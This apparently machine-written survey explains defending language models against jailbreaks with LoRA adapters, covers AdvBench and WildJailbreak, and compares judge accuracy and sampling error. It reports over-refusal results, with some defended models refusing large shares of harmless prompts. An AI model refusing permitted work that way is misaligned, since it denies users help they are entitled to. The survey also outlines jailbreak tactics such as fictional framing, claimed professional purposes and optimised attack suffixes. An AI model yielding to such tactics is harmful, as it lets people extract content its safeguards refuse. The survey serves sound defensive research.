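# Defending language models against jailbreaks with small trained adapters, and measuring the defence on AdvBench and WildJailbreak

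## Jailbreaks, frozen models and adapters

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. One defence keeps all the existing weights frozen (unchanged) and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, to work alongside them. The model without the adapter is called the base model.

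### Why a model that refuses can still be jailbroken

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects malicious requests, pairs each with a safe reply (usually a refusal), and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two replies to each request, one harmful and one harmless, and raises the probability of the harmless one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training adjusts the weights to favour those rewarded as safe. All three methods use a finite set of examples and give the model no rule that defines a harmful request, so its behaviour on requests unlike those examples depends on how far the training generalises.

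Refusal training often doesn't carry over far enough. A plain request for help with a burglary resembles many training examples, but the same request set in a fictional scenario may resemble none of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations in 2023, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the model to be helpful as well as safe, and a prompt that appeals strongly to helpfulness, say by claiming an educational purpose, can override the training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learned language from a very wide range of text but learned to refuse from a much narrower set, so it can understand disguised requests that its refusals don't cover. This is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025)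 describes it as the prominent one, and adds that why particular attacks work remains poorly understood.

A harmful request can fall outside the training examples through a change of grammar alone, without any disguise. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to refuse harmful questions ("how do I...") and another to refuse the same requests rephrased as instructions ("write a guide to..."). The model trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than the model trained on instructions.

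### How a LoRA adapter works

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For each token, every layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by several of these matrices and passes the result on. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

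Ordinary fine-tuning changes the matrices directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, adds something to them instead:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves it untouched.
- W' is the matrix that the model in effect uses while the adapter is on.
- A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. These two thin matrices hold the only numbers that training changes.
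- r is the rank, a number that the developer picks, much smaller than d or k.
- α is a constant, also the developer's choice. The fraction α/r sets how strongly the product BA counts, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune everything when the rank changes.

Given an input vector x of k numbers, A reduces it to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the model adds the scaled result to Wx, the output without the adapter. The adapter's contribution therefore depends on x only through those r numbers. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model, then gradually diverges from it.

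For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full matrix. Lower ranks train even fewer numbers per matrix. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a total of about 3 million trained numbers for a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B.

Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change to its weights, and on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. Refusal may be an especially easy case. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, cite earlier evidence that one or a few directions in the hidden states govern whether a model refuses. They trained a 14-billion-weight model to refuse, using adapters of various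 ranks, and rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. When they retrained all the weights on the same kind of data, the change in most layers had an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100, much of which was probably unnecessary for learning to refuse.

Other adapters edit the model's hidden states instead of its weight matrices. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses one that replaces a hidden state h with h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), where W₁, W₂ and b are small and trained. This adapter compresses and then expands its input much as LoRA does. But a LoRA adapter changes a matrix that the model uses on every token it reads or writes, while this one acts once per reply, on the last token of the prompt, and the model runs unmodified after that. A developer can also fold a LoRA adapter into the matrix it modifies, leaving no separate part, whereas an edit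 at one chosen token has to remain an extra step in the computation.

### Why add an adapter instead of retraining

The simplest reason to use adapters is that training them takes less memory and computation. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of 4 on two of the matrices in each layer, the saved file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Computation falls much less than the number of trained weights, because every training example still has to pass through the whole frozen model. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speedup, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

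Developers can also remove an adapter. They can add (α/r)BA to W before deployment, so that the model runs no slower than before, and subtract it later to recover W. Or they can keep the adapter in its own file, which lets one server hold many adapters and choose between them for each request. If a defence turns out to block legitimate users, developers can remove it the same day, and they can use each new round of attacks to train another adapter. Mou and colleagues recommend LoRA partly for these reasons. However, if the model's weights are public and the adapter is a separate file, anyone who downloads both can run the model without the adapter.

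The third attraction is that an adapter is supposed to disturb the model's other abilities less, but the evidence for this is mixed. Even with W frozen, the model's behaviour can change on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because it computes with W' on both. *CLEAR* (2026) aims to fix this problem with an adapter of variable strength.

The claim still has decent support. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on programming and mathematics. In the usual low-rank settings, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the base model's performance on other tasks. Learning less may matter little for refusal training, since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and Mou and colleagues needed only 4,000 safety examples.

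Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three step-by-step reasoning models to refuse harmful questions. Retraining all the weights made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding. LoRA achieved similar safety and kept reasoning close to its original level. They note that they tested plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and that LoRA was no longer effective when they started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and tried to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

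That second caveat is hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, who worked with ordinary instruction-tuned models and found that LoRA refusal training barely reduced abilities on two of the three they tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered scores by about one point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by about a tenth of a point on a ten-point test of open-ended conversation. The two groups used different training data and different tests, and either could explain the disagreement. Whether adapters preserve abilities therefore needs to be checked on each model rather than assumed.

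LoRA can cause more forgetting than direct retraining, even though it freezes the original matrices. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa, then measured its perplexity on encyclopedia text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 19.6 after LoRA and 16.56 after direct retraining of the same matrices. LoRA also fitted the new mixture better. This was an extreme case, with a rank of 896, no refusal data and only one run of the direct retraining. Defensive adapters typically have far lower ranks and a narrower job, so a reversal this large seems unlikely for them. But any protection against forgetting comes from the change being small and narrow, which freezing the matrix doesn't guarantee.

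### Attack success, over-refusal and capability

Judging any of these defences takes three measurements.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that get an answer judged harmful. If 50 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts get harmful answers, the ASR is 5%. A lower ASR is safer. The judge can be a rule that looks for set phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses, so lower is better.

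Capability is performance on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Higher scores are better, and the relevant measure for a defence is the drop from the base model's score.

A low ASR alone doesn't show that a defence differs from a program that refuses every request. Such a program has an ASR of 0% on any jailbreak test, but it also has an over-refusal rate of 100% and scores zero on mathematics.

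Real training runs come close to it. Mou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on only malicious requests paired with safe replies, once by changing all the weights and once through a LoRA adapter. The attack success rate (ASR) below was measured on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests.

| Mistral 7B | ASR (%) | MMLU, general knowledge | MATH-500, mathematics | HumanEval, coding |
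|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| All weights retrained | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| LoRA adapter | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

The fully retrained model has the lowest ASR, but it is close to useless. MMLU offers four options per question, so blind guessing would score about 25, and a score of 6.25 suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Mou and colleagues read replies from models retrained this way and found that they often refused harmless instructions. The coding score barely changed, so anyone who had used coding as the only capability test would have reported a perfect defence with almost no loss of capability.

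Over-refusal needs its own test, because a model can pass the capability tests and still refuse far too much. Bianchi and colleagues found this in 2023, in one of the earlier studies of safety training through LoRA. They started from Meta's original LLaMA models and Falcon, another open model, all of which had little or no safety training. When they trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on ordinary instructions alone and checked 50 of its replies to malicious ones by hand, 44 were unsafe. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained on the mixture with LoRA at rank 4. Adding just 100 safety examples lowered harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Capability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

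But the model with 2,000 safety examples also gave over-cautious replies to more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind, so the model had learned to refuse because of a suspicious word alone. Their harmful test prompts were direct requests, and they expected that skilled attackers would still find jailbreaks. The same adapter weights held both the safety training and the model's ability to follow instructions, so the safety training couldn't be removed separately.

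Over-refusal on this scale still occurs. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines ways to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning has eroded them. One repair raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of the harmless prompts.

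## AdvBench and WildJailbreak: what they contain and how answers are scored

AdvBench and WildJailbreak are public prompt sets for measuring how often a model answers harmful requests. The requests in AdvBench are short and blunt. WildJailbreak has long, disguised ones, along with harmless requests in similar disguises. A score on either set depends heavily on the judge used to grade the answers, and it is less informative if the defence was trained on similar prompts.

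### AdvBench

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to test an automated attack. The first part of AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings, which are short texts such as threats, profanity and misinformation, between 3 and 44 tokens long. An attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs exactly that text. The second part contains 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions on the same themes. An attack succeeds on a behaviour if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. Tests of defences generally use the behaviours, so "AdvBench" usually means that part alone.

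The researchers wrote some examples by hand and had a language model without safety training generate more like them. Their paper reports 500 behaviours, but later papers, including *Behind the Mask* (2025) and *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024), report 520.

The list has some well-known faults. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), several dozen of the requests amount to asking how to build a bomb, so a model can do well on a noticeable part of the test by learning to refuse that one request. Other requests, such as one for a music video, are impossible for a text model. Many of the answers are also easy to find without a language model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found them for half.

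A bigger problem for testing a defence is that safety-trained models already refuse nearly all of these requests. In 2023, Zou and colleagues sent 388 of them to five commercial models, first as written and then with attack suffixes, strings of tokens that a search algorithm had optimised on other models. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked.

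| Model | ASR, plain request (%) | ASR, with attack suffixes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 all score 0% on the plain requests, but from 2.1% to 66% under attack. If a base model already refuses almost every plain request, a final score of 0% is weak evidence that a defence had any effect. The plain requests are still useful for testing models with little safety training and for checking whether a defence has damaged ordinary refusals.

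Adding an attack makes AdvBench informative again, but the score then depends on which attack is used. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks on Llama 2 7B with 100 harmful requests, 18 of them from AdvBench. Three of the attacks alone would have made the model look very robust, since two never succeeded and Zou and colleagues' suffix method succeeded 3% of the time. The fourth succeeded 90% of the time.

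### WildJailbreak

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak. Its team, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two other universities, wanted disguises that real people use, so they collected them from public logs of chatbot conversations:

1. They took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, sent the users' messages to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply.
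2. They read about 200 of these messages and defined 35 tactics, such as setting the request in a fictional world or claiming a professional reason for it.
3. GPT-4 went through the whole collection, separated each underlying request from the tactics around it, and named any new tactics. This gave 105,438 instances, which the team grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. The average message used about six.
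4. To produce new jailbreaks, they gave a language model a plain harmful request and between two and seven tactics drawn from the 500 most common groups, and told it to rewrite the request using them.
5. Two classifiers filtered out rewrites that had drifted to another subject or had lost their harmful content.

The tactics come from real users, but language models wrote the prompts. The team applied the same process to harmless requests, which gave the training set four types of prompt.

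| Type | Training examples | An example from the set, paraphrased | Reply it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A request for a list of undercover agents | Refusal |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | A question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi | Answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A supposed memory-research project that needs a named patient's therapy records | Refusal |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A question about bias against left-handed people, phrased in code words | Answer |

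That makes 261,534 examples in total. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, with instructions to make the refusals as helpful as possible, for instance by suggesting a legitimate alternative. Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same refusal as its plain version. The dataset includes adversarial benign prompts because a model that sees disguises only around harmful requests can learn to refuse harmless requests that are disguised in the same way.

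The evaluation set contains only adversarial prompts. For the harmful ones, the team took plain requests from HarmBench that don't appear in the training set and disguised each with one to five tactics from the same 500 groups. They ran the resulting 12,000 or so candidates through the weakest model in each of several families and kept those that jailbroke at least one model, which left 2,000.

That last step makes the test harder. It also means that the ASR is the success rate among attacks that had already worked on some weak model, so the rate for unselected attacks of the same kind is probably lower. When the team tested existing models on the 2,000 prompts, Mistral 7B had an ASR of 76.2% and Llama 3 8B had 14.8%. The Mistral figure is well above the 56.70% that Mou and colleagues measured, perhaps because the model version, judge or selection of prompts differed.

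It isn't clear how many adversarial benign prompts there are. The main text of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives 250, while the appendix on how the team built the set gives 210, each of which at least three people judged harmless. The team's own experiments seem to have used 250, because every refusal rate the paper reports on these prompts is a multiple of 0.4%, or one prompt in 250. Some models have a rate of 0.4% or 0.8%, and no whole number of refusals out of 210 rounds to either figure. Other papers may have used either count, which is worth checking before comparing their benign scores.

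### Companion test sets

Four other collections often appear alongside these two. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. The 400 text behaviours include 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, and 100 requests with a specific context that makes them hard to satisfy with a web search. JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

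XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts in ten categories. Many of the prompts contain words that look alarming out of context. CoCoNot covers a wider range of requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with, including both unsafe and unanswerable questions. It also includes similar-looking requests that the model should answer.

These collections draw on one another, so a defence that does well on all of them has passed several similar tests. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's ordinary requests partly on AdvBench. Chao and colleagues took 45 of their 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. WildJailbreak's harmful evaluation prompts are disguised HarmBench requests.

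### How judges disagree

The simplest of the three kinds of judge is a program that searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text.

The second kind is a safety classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. WildGuard, a 7-billion-weight model that Ai2 released alongside WildJailbreak, is one example. HarmBench has its own classifier, which takes both the request and the reply as input and judges whether the reply fulfils the request. The WildJailbreak team used HarmBench's classifier to score replies to their harmful prompts, and GPT-4 to detect refusals of the harmless ones.

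The third is a general-purpose language model given written instructions (a rubric) on what counts as a success. This method can make finer distinctions, but the verdicts depend on the rubric's wording and on the model that applies it. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often refused to act as a judge.

Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep a biscuit recipe secret, and a customer gets this reply: "I'm sorry, I can't share our recipe. Broadly, though, you cream butter with brown sugar, add flour and a little miso, and bake until golden." The phrase matcher finds an apology and records a refusal. A classifier trained only on clean refusals and complete recipes could label it either way. A language model told to judge whether the reply tried to give the recipe records a successful attack. If told to judge whether someone could bake the biscuits from the reply, the same model might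 record a failed attack, because there are no quantities. If the chatbot had instead ignored the question and described the history of biscuits, the phrase matcher would have recorded a successful attack, because the reply contains no refusal phrases.

Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to a different request, and many earlier judges failed. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, as with broken malicious code. This is sensible for measuring refusal because it stops an incompetent model from looking safe. But it means that ASR measures how readily a model complies more than how much damage its reply could do.

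Chao and colleagues measured the disagreement. They collected 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, and had three experts label each of the 200 replies. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The first three columns of numbers in the table below are Chao and colleagues' results. The last column is calculated from those results, since the error rates imply that 110 of the 300 replies (36.7%) were truly harmful.

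| Judge | Agreement with human labels (%) | Harmless replies marked harmful (%) | Harmful replies missed (%) | All replies marked harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 | 74.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 49.0 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 39.7 |
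| Llama 3 70B with a rubric | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 42.0 |

On the same 300 replies, phrase matching labels twice as many harmful as the experts did, and the original Llama Guard labels little more than half as many. The table makes the HarmBench classifier look somewhat worse than it would in an ordinary ASR test, because many of its false alarms were on the 100 harmless examples, and an ordinary test has no such prompts. The same is probably true of phrase matching. Even so, the gaps are larger than many of the improvements researchers report for defences.

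Judge errors can also favour one defence over another. If training makes a model reply with a stock apology, a phrase matcher will count the reply as a refusal even when harmful text follows. If another defence makes the model answer harmful requests with nonsense, a phrase matcher will count every such reply as a successful attack.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the model generates could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under phrase matching. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

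All of this can make results differ greatly between papers. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests, and the attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 56 of them. Chao and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model, with the same batch size and number of steps but on their own 100 requests, and it succeeded on 3. They attribute the lower success rates in their tests mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

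### How much a few hundred prompts can show

Suppose a defended model gives no harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench requests. Its true ASR, meaning the rate over an endless supply of similar requests, could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 520 independent tries is (1 − p)^520. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

So the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%. At that rate, 1,000 such requests would produce around six harmful answers. When a test produces no harmful answers, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 3% for JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests.

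Even the 0.6% limit is optimistic, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent evidence, and several dozen requests about bombs clearly aren't independent. If the 520 prompts carry only as much information as 300 independent ones, the limit rises to 1%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, under the same attack.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for over-refusal on WildJailbreak, because there are few benign prompts. Suppose the measured rate is 10% in each case below. The 95% interval is the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. It is calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples.

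| Prompts | Count at 10% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful | 200 | 8.8% to 11.4% |
| 250 benign | 25 | 6.9% to 14.3% |
| 210 benign | 21 | 6.6% to 14.8% |

The confidence interval for a score on 210 benign prompts is about three times as wide as for one on 2,000 harmful prompts. Two defences with measured over-refusal rates of 7% and 12% may therefore not differ at all. Reporting both the harmful and the benign score to one decimal place obscures how much less certain the benign one is.

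The interval for the 2,000 harmful prompts is probably too narrow as well. The team built them from HarmBench's 200 ordinary requests, so each request appears about ten times on average, in different disguises. If a model tends to refuse all versions of a request or answer all of them, the 2,000 prompts give much less information than 2,000 unrelated ones would. If it always does, the effective sample size is 200, and the interval is as wide as the one for the benign prompts.

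None of these intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes, and collecting more prompts doesn't lower the judge's error rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a perfectly safe model will have a measured ASR of about 1%, whether it is tested on 520 prompts or 52,000.

### Training and testing on the same dataset

A test is meant to predict how a model will respond to prompts its developers didn't anticipate. When a defence is trained and tested on the same dataset, its score mostly shows whether it learned that dataset.

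AdvBench has no official training split, so researchers make their own. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, for example, set aside 10 of the 520 requests for training and validation and ran its attacks on the other 510. Near-duplicate requests can end up on both sides of such a split. If someone divides AdvBench randomly in half, both halves will almost certainly contain requests to build a bomb.

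WildJailbreak's training and evaluation prompts start from different harmful requests, but their disguises come from the same 500 groups of tactics. The team edited some common opening phrases to vary the wording, and they describe the evaluation set as in-domain, meaning that its prompts are of the same kind as those in the training set. A defence could therefore do well on it by recognising the style of these prompts and still fail on an unfamiliar style.

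The team's experiments show how much this can matter. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions, either alone or with different parts of WildJailbreak mixed in, and ran each model on several test sets. "Do Anything Now" below is a separate collection of handwritten jailbreak templates.

| Safety data in training | WildJailbreak harmful, ASR (%) | "Do Anything Now", ASR (%) | HarmBench plain, ASR (%) | WildJailbreak benign, refused (%) | XSTest safe, refused (%) |
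|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four types | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Plain types only | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 1.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 54.8 | 7.2 |

Training on all four types cut the ASR on WildJailbreak's own test by 98%, from 71.0% to 1.7%, and on the hand-written templates by 79%, from 66.0% to 14.0%. The second result is good evidence that the training carried over to other jailbreaks. But about one template attack in seven still worked, so the 1.7% was a poor guide to how well the defence would do on the templates.

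The model in the last row, trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone, has the lowest ASR on WildJailbreak in the table, at 1.0%. But it answered 32.1% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, the same kind of request that the team used to build the disguised prompts it refused. It also refused 54.8% of the disguised harmless prompts. It most likely learned to refuse elaborate, jailbreak-like writing and learned much less about harm. XSTest alone would not have revealed this over-refusal, because its prompts are short and plain. The model refused 7.2% of the safe prompts there, slightly fewer than the model trained with no safety data.

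To limit this problem, HarmBench divides its behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and developers may not tune an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on any others that mean the same thing. Judges need a similar separation, since a method that optimises against a judge during training can learn to exploit its mistakes. Chao and colleagues bar submissions to JailbreakBench from using its official judge for this reason. For WildJailbreak, a researcher could go further and hold out whole tactics, for example by removing every fictional scenario from the training data and testing on fictional scenarios alone.

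## LoRA adapters trained on examples of refusal

The simplest adapter defence trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce example refusals to harmful prompts. On ordinary chat models, it can greatly reduce successful jailbreaks with a small loss of capability. Its effect on over-refusal is less clear. The two studies that did most to promote the method didn't measure over-refusal, and later work found that the choice of replies in the training data can change the over-refusal rate by tens of percentage points.

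### The training procedure

1. Collect harmful prompts, which can be plain requests, jailbreaks or a mixture.
2. Pair each prompt with a safe reply written by a person or another model.
3. Freeze all the model's weights, and add the two thin matrices A and B alongside each weight matrix that the adapter will modify.
4. Run the model on a prompt and its safe reply, and record the probability it gives to each token of the reply.
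5. Adjust A and B slightly to raise those probabilities, then move on to the next examples. Training typically goes through the whole dataset several times.

The quantity that training lowers, called the loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the reply's token number t, and p is the probability with the adapter on. Suppose a model is about to comply, and gives the first token of the refusal a probability of only 1%. That token adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, it adds about 0.1. The rest of a stock refusal is easy to predict after its first few words, even for an untrained model, so those later tokens add little. Much of the training pressure therefore falls on how the reply begins.

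*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss as one of four terms in its defence. Training with this loss alone takes very little compute. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model on a set of short refusals in about ten minutes on eight H200 graphics processors, even though it updated all the weights.

### Results on chat models

In October 2025, Mou and colleagues tested this method on four instruction-tuned models. Their 4,000 training pairs came from SafeEdit, a dataset of harmful requests in nine categories, combined with 15 kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the safe replies, and SafeEdit's developers checked them with a classifier and corrected unsafe ones by hand. The adapters had rank 8, except on the largest model, where rank 16 worked best. The team used Llama Guard 2 to judge the models' answers.

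For comparison, they also retrained all the weights, once on the refusals alone and once with 12,000 ordinary instructions mixed in. The table gives results for three of the four models, leaving out the Mistral model discussed earlier. MT-Bench is a test of open-ended conversation, scored out of ten.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
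| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| All weights, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| All weights, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
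| Qwen2.5 14B, before | 29.55 | 8.17 | 75.49 | 74.8 |
| All weights, refusals only | 0.10 | 7.07 | 45.18 | 59.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 14.50 | 7.24 | 74.68 | 65.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 6.10 | 7.97 | 73.25 | 71.0 |

The comparison with the refusals-only runs is a little unfair to full fine-tuning. Those models reached an ASR of almost zero, lower than most of the LoRA models, but lost capability in the process. Stopping earlier might have given a better balance. The mixed-data runs are a fairer comparison, and LoRA still had a lower ASR and better conversation and mathematics scores on all three models. Full fine-tuning scored higher only on MMLU, for Llama and the larger Qwen. The LoRA adapter also lowered the larger Qwen's mathematics score by 3.8 points, so it did not fully preserve capability.

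The training method also affects the results. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with DPO instead, the models kept slightly more of their capability on most tests, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell only to 29.40% for the smaller Qwen model and 11.15% for Llama.

SafeEdit and WildJailbreak are separate collections, so the low attack success rate is decent evidence that the refusals carry over to jailbreaks written by other people. However, all of the attacks were static, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would keep producing new prompts. They leave that problem for later work.

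They report no over-refusal score. They noticed over-refusal in the fully retrained models by reading replies, but report no such check for the LoRA models. This omission is strange because they had benign prompts to test with. They count 2,210 prompts in WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which fits 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. They evidently scored only the harmful ones, since every ASR they report on the set is a multiple of 0.05%, or one prompt in 2,000.

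The capability scores are only indirect evidence against over-refusal. MMLU counts an answer only if it starts with the correct letter, so a model that refused ordinary questions would score lower, but few MMLU questions look dangerous enough to test whether the model refuses harmless questions that seem harmful.

### Adding patches in rounds

Mou and colleagues call their adapters plug-and-play safety patches, because a developer can train another one after each round of attacks without rebalancing the whole training mixture. To simulate these rounds, they split SafeEdit's 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added one group per round.

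| Training so far | Qwen2.5 7B, ASR (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 18.30 | 54.48 |
| Round 1 | 32.55 | 70.18 | 10.80 | 54.06 |
| Round 2 | 21.70 | 70.00 | 5.75 | 53.54 |
| Round 3 | 14.55 | 69.83 | 1.50 | 53.70 |
| All the data at once | 7.80 | 69.47 | 0.45 | 53.49 |

The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell in every round, and the MMLU score barely changed. Running the same three rounds on Llama with DPO on all the weights lowered the MMLU score to 44.65. However, more attacks succeeded after patching in rounds than after training on everything at once, about twice as many on Qwen.

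The experiment supports adding patches but provides little evidence about removing them, because Mou and colleagues report only additions. A single LoRA adapter is easy to remove, but removing one from a stack is less simple. If each patch is trained with the earlier ones in place, taking out the first leaves a combination that nobody has tested.

### Results on reasoning models

Training a reasoning model to write out a chain of thought before answering often weakens its refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Developers can restore the refusals afterwards, but the model then tends to reason worse. *Safety Tax* named this loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax".

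In July 2025, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to use LoRA to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without weakening their reasoning. They trained three open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the DirectRefusal dataset from *Safety Tax*. Each reply in DirectRefusal is a short thought that the model should not answer the question, followed by a refusal. They added rank-1 adapters to the feed-forward part of each layer, the part that processes each token separately, and saved a copy of the model after each of ten passes through the data.

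Saving all those copies makes the comparison with full fine-tuning more convincing because it shows the whole range of trade-offs, not just the one at an arbitrary stopping point. LoRA largely preserved reasoning. There were small losses, such as in the 14-billion-weight model's coding and the 8-billion-weight model's mathematics, while the smallest model sometimes improved.

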